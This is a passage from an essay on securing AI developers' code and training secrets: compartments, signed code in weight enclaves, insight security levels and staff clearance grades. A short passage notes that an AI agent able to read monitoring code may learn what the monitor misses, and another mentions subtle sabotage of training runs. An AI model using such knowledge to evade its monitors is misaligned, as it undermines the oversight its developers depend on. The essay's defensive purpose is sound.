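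Serving software reduces the cost of every request, so the savings grow with the number of customers. But on-call engineers must be able to read the code at any hour, and because outside attackers can send it input, the company benefits from having many people look for flaws. Some of the best methods are also public, including one that manages a model's stored intermediate results much as an operating system manages memory. A company can limit this code to its technical staff without building an enclave.

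The program that runs evaluations can stay open, but unpublished questions and answers need protection. If the answers end up in a model's training data, a high score no longer proves much. This can happen inside the company, because developers may train models on their own code. The rules for predicting a large model's performance from small experiments are scaling results, and the company should store them with its other scaling results.

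### Who may read the code and who may change it

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mostly study who may read the code, and discuss tampering only where it affects secrecy. But for some code, an attacker gains little by reading it and a great deal by changing it.

An attacker who reads the program that checks whether a user may download a model's weights still needs permission from an authorized person, if the program is well designed. But changing one line could let the attacker make it approve everybody. The same is true of the code that controls which software may run on the training cluster and the code that sends requests through the safeguards.

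*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that sets out strict controls of this kind. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to withstand attacks from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The draft puts the machines with direct access to the most powerful models into "weight enclaves". Only code that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed may run there, and engineers may not write code interactively inside. The AI chips themselves must check the signatures.

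Researchers can try code without a full review if they work outside the weight enclaves, on a network that still has no connection to the outside world. AI models also run their own experiments there, on confined machines with few privileges. This arrangement, which resembles the one at Los Alamos, slows researchers down where a mistake could release the weights, but not where it would only spoil an experiment.

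Signing each program isn't quite enough, because Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to get data out. One possible remedy is to merge the operations into larger units, check each unit and allow no other combinations. They also want two people to approve sensitive actions involving the protected models or their keys.

Wide read access can help with all this, because more engineers can spot a suspicious change, but it can also help someone who wants to do damage. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that stolen algorithmic secrets could lead to better-informed sabotage. Someone who knows the recipe knows which number to change to make a run slightly worse without anyone noticing for weeks. Recipes and reward rules therefore need strict limits on who can change them as well as who can read them.

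Detection rules need both for another reason. Like the thresholds of a fraud filter, they work less well against someone who knows them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe "canary traps", slightly altered copies of a secret that show who leaked it. These work only if the recipients don't know what the company altered. AI agents, which Thiergart says developers must treat as a new kind of insider, pose the same problem, since an agent that can read the monitoring code may learn what the monitor misses. The program that applies the rules can be open, but the rules and thresholds should be closed to most staff and to the models being monitored.

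The table below gives a default for each class of code. "Strict" means that two people approve each change and the company tests and signs the code before it runs on protected machines.

| Code | Who may read it | Control over changes | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased recipes | Enclave | Strict | Long, valuable and invisible to customers |
| Data filters and mixtures | Enclave | Strict | Useful for many architectures |
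| Reward rules, tasks and graders | Enclave, including safety reviewers | Strict | Valuable, and errors affect the model's behavior |
| Scaling results and failed experiments | Enclave, with a very short list | Normal | Valuable and easy to remember |
| Architecture definitions | Enclave until release | Normal | Many people need them, and weights reveal them |
| Training framework | Technical staff | Strict for protected runs | Most research depends on it |
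| Chip-level code | Technical staff, except for unreleased architectures | Strict for protected runs | Tied to particular chips |
| Serving software | Technical staff | Strict | Outsiders can send it input |
| Evaluations | Programs open, unpublished questions closed | Normal | Leaked answers spoil the test |
| Code that guards weights | Technical staff | Strict | Tampering is the main danger |
| Detection rules and thresholds | A small security team | Strict | Readers can avoid them |
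| Client software and shipped harnesses | All engineers | Normal, with a checked release | Customers have a copy |
| Billing and office tools | All engineers | Normal | They contain no training methods |
| Copies of open-source projects | All engineers | Checks before use | Anyone can download them |

The verdict on the code that guards weights is the most open to dispute. A company that has found flaws in this code but not yet fixed them has good reason to limit who can read it for a while. But as with Microsoft's products, the company shouldn't count on secrecy.

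### An open framework and a closed recipe

The table puts the training framework outside the enclave and the recipe inside, although both run in the same program. A company can separate them by keeping them in different repositories. The open repository contains the framework and a published recipe, such as Olmo 3's, which any engineer can use for testing. The closed one contains the real configuration files, the unpublished methods and the results.

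When an authorized researcher starts a run, the system fetches the settings from the closed repository, combines them with the framework on the training machines and deletes the combined copy afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a very similar method, called "just-in-time coalescing". They also advise companies to encrypt any memory that a machine writes to disk, so that the settings don't survive there. The run's logs go straight back to the closed repository.

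Most engineers could then do most of their work without special access. An engineer improving how the framework recovers from crashes doesn't need to know the learning rate. If a fault appears only with the real settings, the company can give that engineer a few hours' access, tied to a record of the problem. This should reduce, though not eliminate, the debugging delays that make strict compartments so burdensome.

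The main difficulty is that a framework can reveal a method even if the settings are kept elsewhere. Suppose DeepSeek had kept its cap of 10 secret but left an option called "maximum gate value" in the open code. A reader would learn that DeepSeek limits this quantity and could find a good value with a few experiments. The leaked Yandex files revealed ranking factors in much the same way. An unpublished method therefore has to go into the closed repository as a separate module, and the open framework should have only a general slot for it. If Muon were still secret, for example, its ten lines would go into the closed repository, and the open framework would only call "the optimizer".

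To protect an enclave, engineers would have to keep names that hint at its contents out of the open code, its comments and its error messages, and they will sometimes forget. Dashboards and saved copies of a model can also reveal settings. Each AI assistant needs the same access limits as the person using it.

Even with these leaks, the split is probably the best choice for most developers. It protects the long, detailed part of the recipe and spares most of the people who would otherwise lose time. It would fail at a company whose main advantage is in the framework itself, such as a way of training across distant data centers that nobody else has managed. That company should restrict access to the part that makes this possible.

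### Dr. Chen's question at five levels

A company that has chosen what to protect must also decide how strongly to protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker and including the measures of the levels below it. They return to Dr. Chen, the data researcher who needs to know how a recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

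The first level should stop amateurs, roughly one person with some security knowledge, a few days and $1,000. Chen logs in with a second proof of identity, asks her colleague on a company messaging system, then opens the training team's repository and reads the entire recipe. The company has secured the systems, but every employee, and anyone who takes over a single account, can read everything.

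The second level aims to stop a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000 who is looking for easy targets. Chen can't open the training team's repository, so her manager asks the team's leader, who sends a summary. This protects the recipe fairly well with little burden, but it depends on managers' judgment, and no technical control stops a helpful leader from sending too much.

The third level protects against criminal groups and insiders. A criminal group has about ten experienced people, several months and $1 million, while an insider may have much less money but already has access. The training team is now codenamed Alpine and the data team Summit, and everyone in a compartment signs an agreement specific to it. A researcher in Alpine writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. The system raises an alert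 because Alpine has never sent Summit anything. An employee who tried to collect secrets from one team after another would leave a trail of such records and alerts.

At the fourth level, the opponent is a leading state-backed group on an ordinary operation, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. Two people in Alpine have to approve Chen's request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique mark, so the company can trace a leak back to her. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every Summit server still can't read Alpine's files. If Chen quotes the summary in another document, the operating system restricts where she can send that document too.

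The fifth level is meant to defend against the few operations that the most capable states care about most, with about 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. At this level, Chen doesn't know who works in Alpine. Her question goes through administrators who aren't allowed to know the technical details. Two Alpine researchers prepare the answer in a shielded building, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it on a storage device to a handover point. Nobody works on these insights from home, and some staff may have to live on site.

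Enclaves begin at the third level, where technical controls start to enforce the compartments. This level seems a sensible target for the recipes, data filters, reward rules and scaling results in the table. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare it to what security-conscious defense contractors already do. It is also the first level designed to stop insiders, who appear in several of the known cases. Most other code needs only the first two levels, which are largely ordinary good practice.

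The top two levels are harder to justify for any particular piece of code. A shielded building can take years to plan and build, and many training methods will be obsolete or public before it opens, so a company would have to build it for the secrets it expects to have in 2029. This could still be reasonable if AI systems take over much of AI research, since the methods they find may be worth far more than today's. Thiergart and colleagues give a developer close to this point as a primary use case for their standard, so they concentrate on the measures that take longest to prepare.

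The staffing rules would also cause problems. At the fifth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit some insights to people cleared under one country's system. Thiergart said that a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, some of them perhaps irreplaceable. She considered US clearance procedures too slow for the industry, and thought the extreme compartmentalization typical of governments would reduce productivity too much.

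### Grading jobs instead of files

The SL5 Task Force also assigns staff jobs one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), from SenL-1 for ordinary company access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. As the level rises, the company checks people more deeply and more often, from every 18 months to every 13, and places more limits on their lives. People at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they also report their travel, and at SenL-5 they accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

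Such grades could cover what people remember, which a repository's access list can't. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly proposes that AI companies design their own clearance-like systems to protect against insiders. But the SenL grades depend on a person's access to the most powerful models and to security-critical infrastructure. A researcher who knows the whole recipe but never handles the weights might therefore get a lower grade than an administrator who handles them without knowing how the company trained them. The Task Force leaves detailed definitions to a separate document, which could close this gap. For an enclave of training code, a company should grade people by the methods they know as well as the systems they can access.

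The standard does count AI research and software among the assets to protect, if they could help an adversary develop comparable models. Its most distinctive defenses still suit weights better. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled on a figure, so take 10 kilobytes a second as an example:

| Stolen item | Size | Time to send |
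|---|---|---|
| Weights of DeepSeek's larger V4 model | about 800 gigabytes | 2.5 years |
| The Mistral repositories offered for sale | about 5 gigabytes | 6 days |
| A configuration file | 10 kilobytes | 1 second |

At this speed, the weights would probably be obsolete before a thief had copied them all, and the company would have a long time to notice. The thief could copy the configuration file almost immediately. The limit also applies only at the edge of the weight enclaves, and researchers develop most new methods outside them, so a company that follows the standard closely would still need separate rules for its recipes.

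Developers' safety frameworks have had a similar emphasis. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both defined their main security goals in terms of preventing the theft of model weights. A company could meet such a goal and still let most of its engineers read its training recipes. One reason to put weights first is that a thief can use them immediately and can remove the safety training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also treat protecting weights as a precondition for protecting insights, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. They accept that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights. But a company should choose this deliberately, after considering its insights as well as its weights.

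### One secret in three places

The table above matches security measures to types of insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to do this because a single insight usually exists in several forms. A thief who can't copy the code for a training recipe may still steal a document that describes it or get one of its authors to talk. They argue that a list assigning one measure to each type would be incomplete and could mislead people into thinking they had protected the recipe when they had protected only one form of it.

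This is the best argument against sorting code at all, and for small secrets it is mostly right. If 300 people know that a rival should cap a certain number at 10, it hardly matters which repository contains the line of code that does this. In the earlier model of how long secrets last, too, an enclave adds little time when other leaks are frequent.

A company has to sort its code because every repository needs an access list. If it refuses to distinguish between its billing system and its data filters, it will either open both or restrict both. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to use the six properties to decide which insights to classify and protect. They suggest that companies can base compartments on differences in access and medium, and tighten them for insights that transfer unusually well or last unusually long. Their objection is to treating the type of insight as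 a complete guide to how it should be protected.

A company can meet most of this objection by attaching the label to the insight instead of the file. If the data mixture is closed, so are the slides that describe it, the chat channel where the team discusses it and the logs that record it. The people who know it get the training and the exit interview that go with that label. The company can use the table to decide where to start.

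Labels also need an end date, or the enclave will keep growing. Employees have little reason to remove a label, since nobody gets into trouble for keeping an old method secret. A company could make each label expire after a year unless its owner renews it, and remove it at once if someone publishes the method. After OpenAI published the technique behind DeepSeek's cap, for example, DeepSeek would have gained very little by hiding the line of code that applied it, though it might still have had a reason to hide the number.
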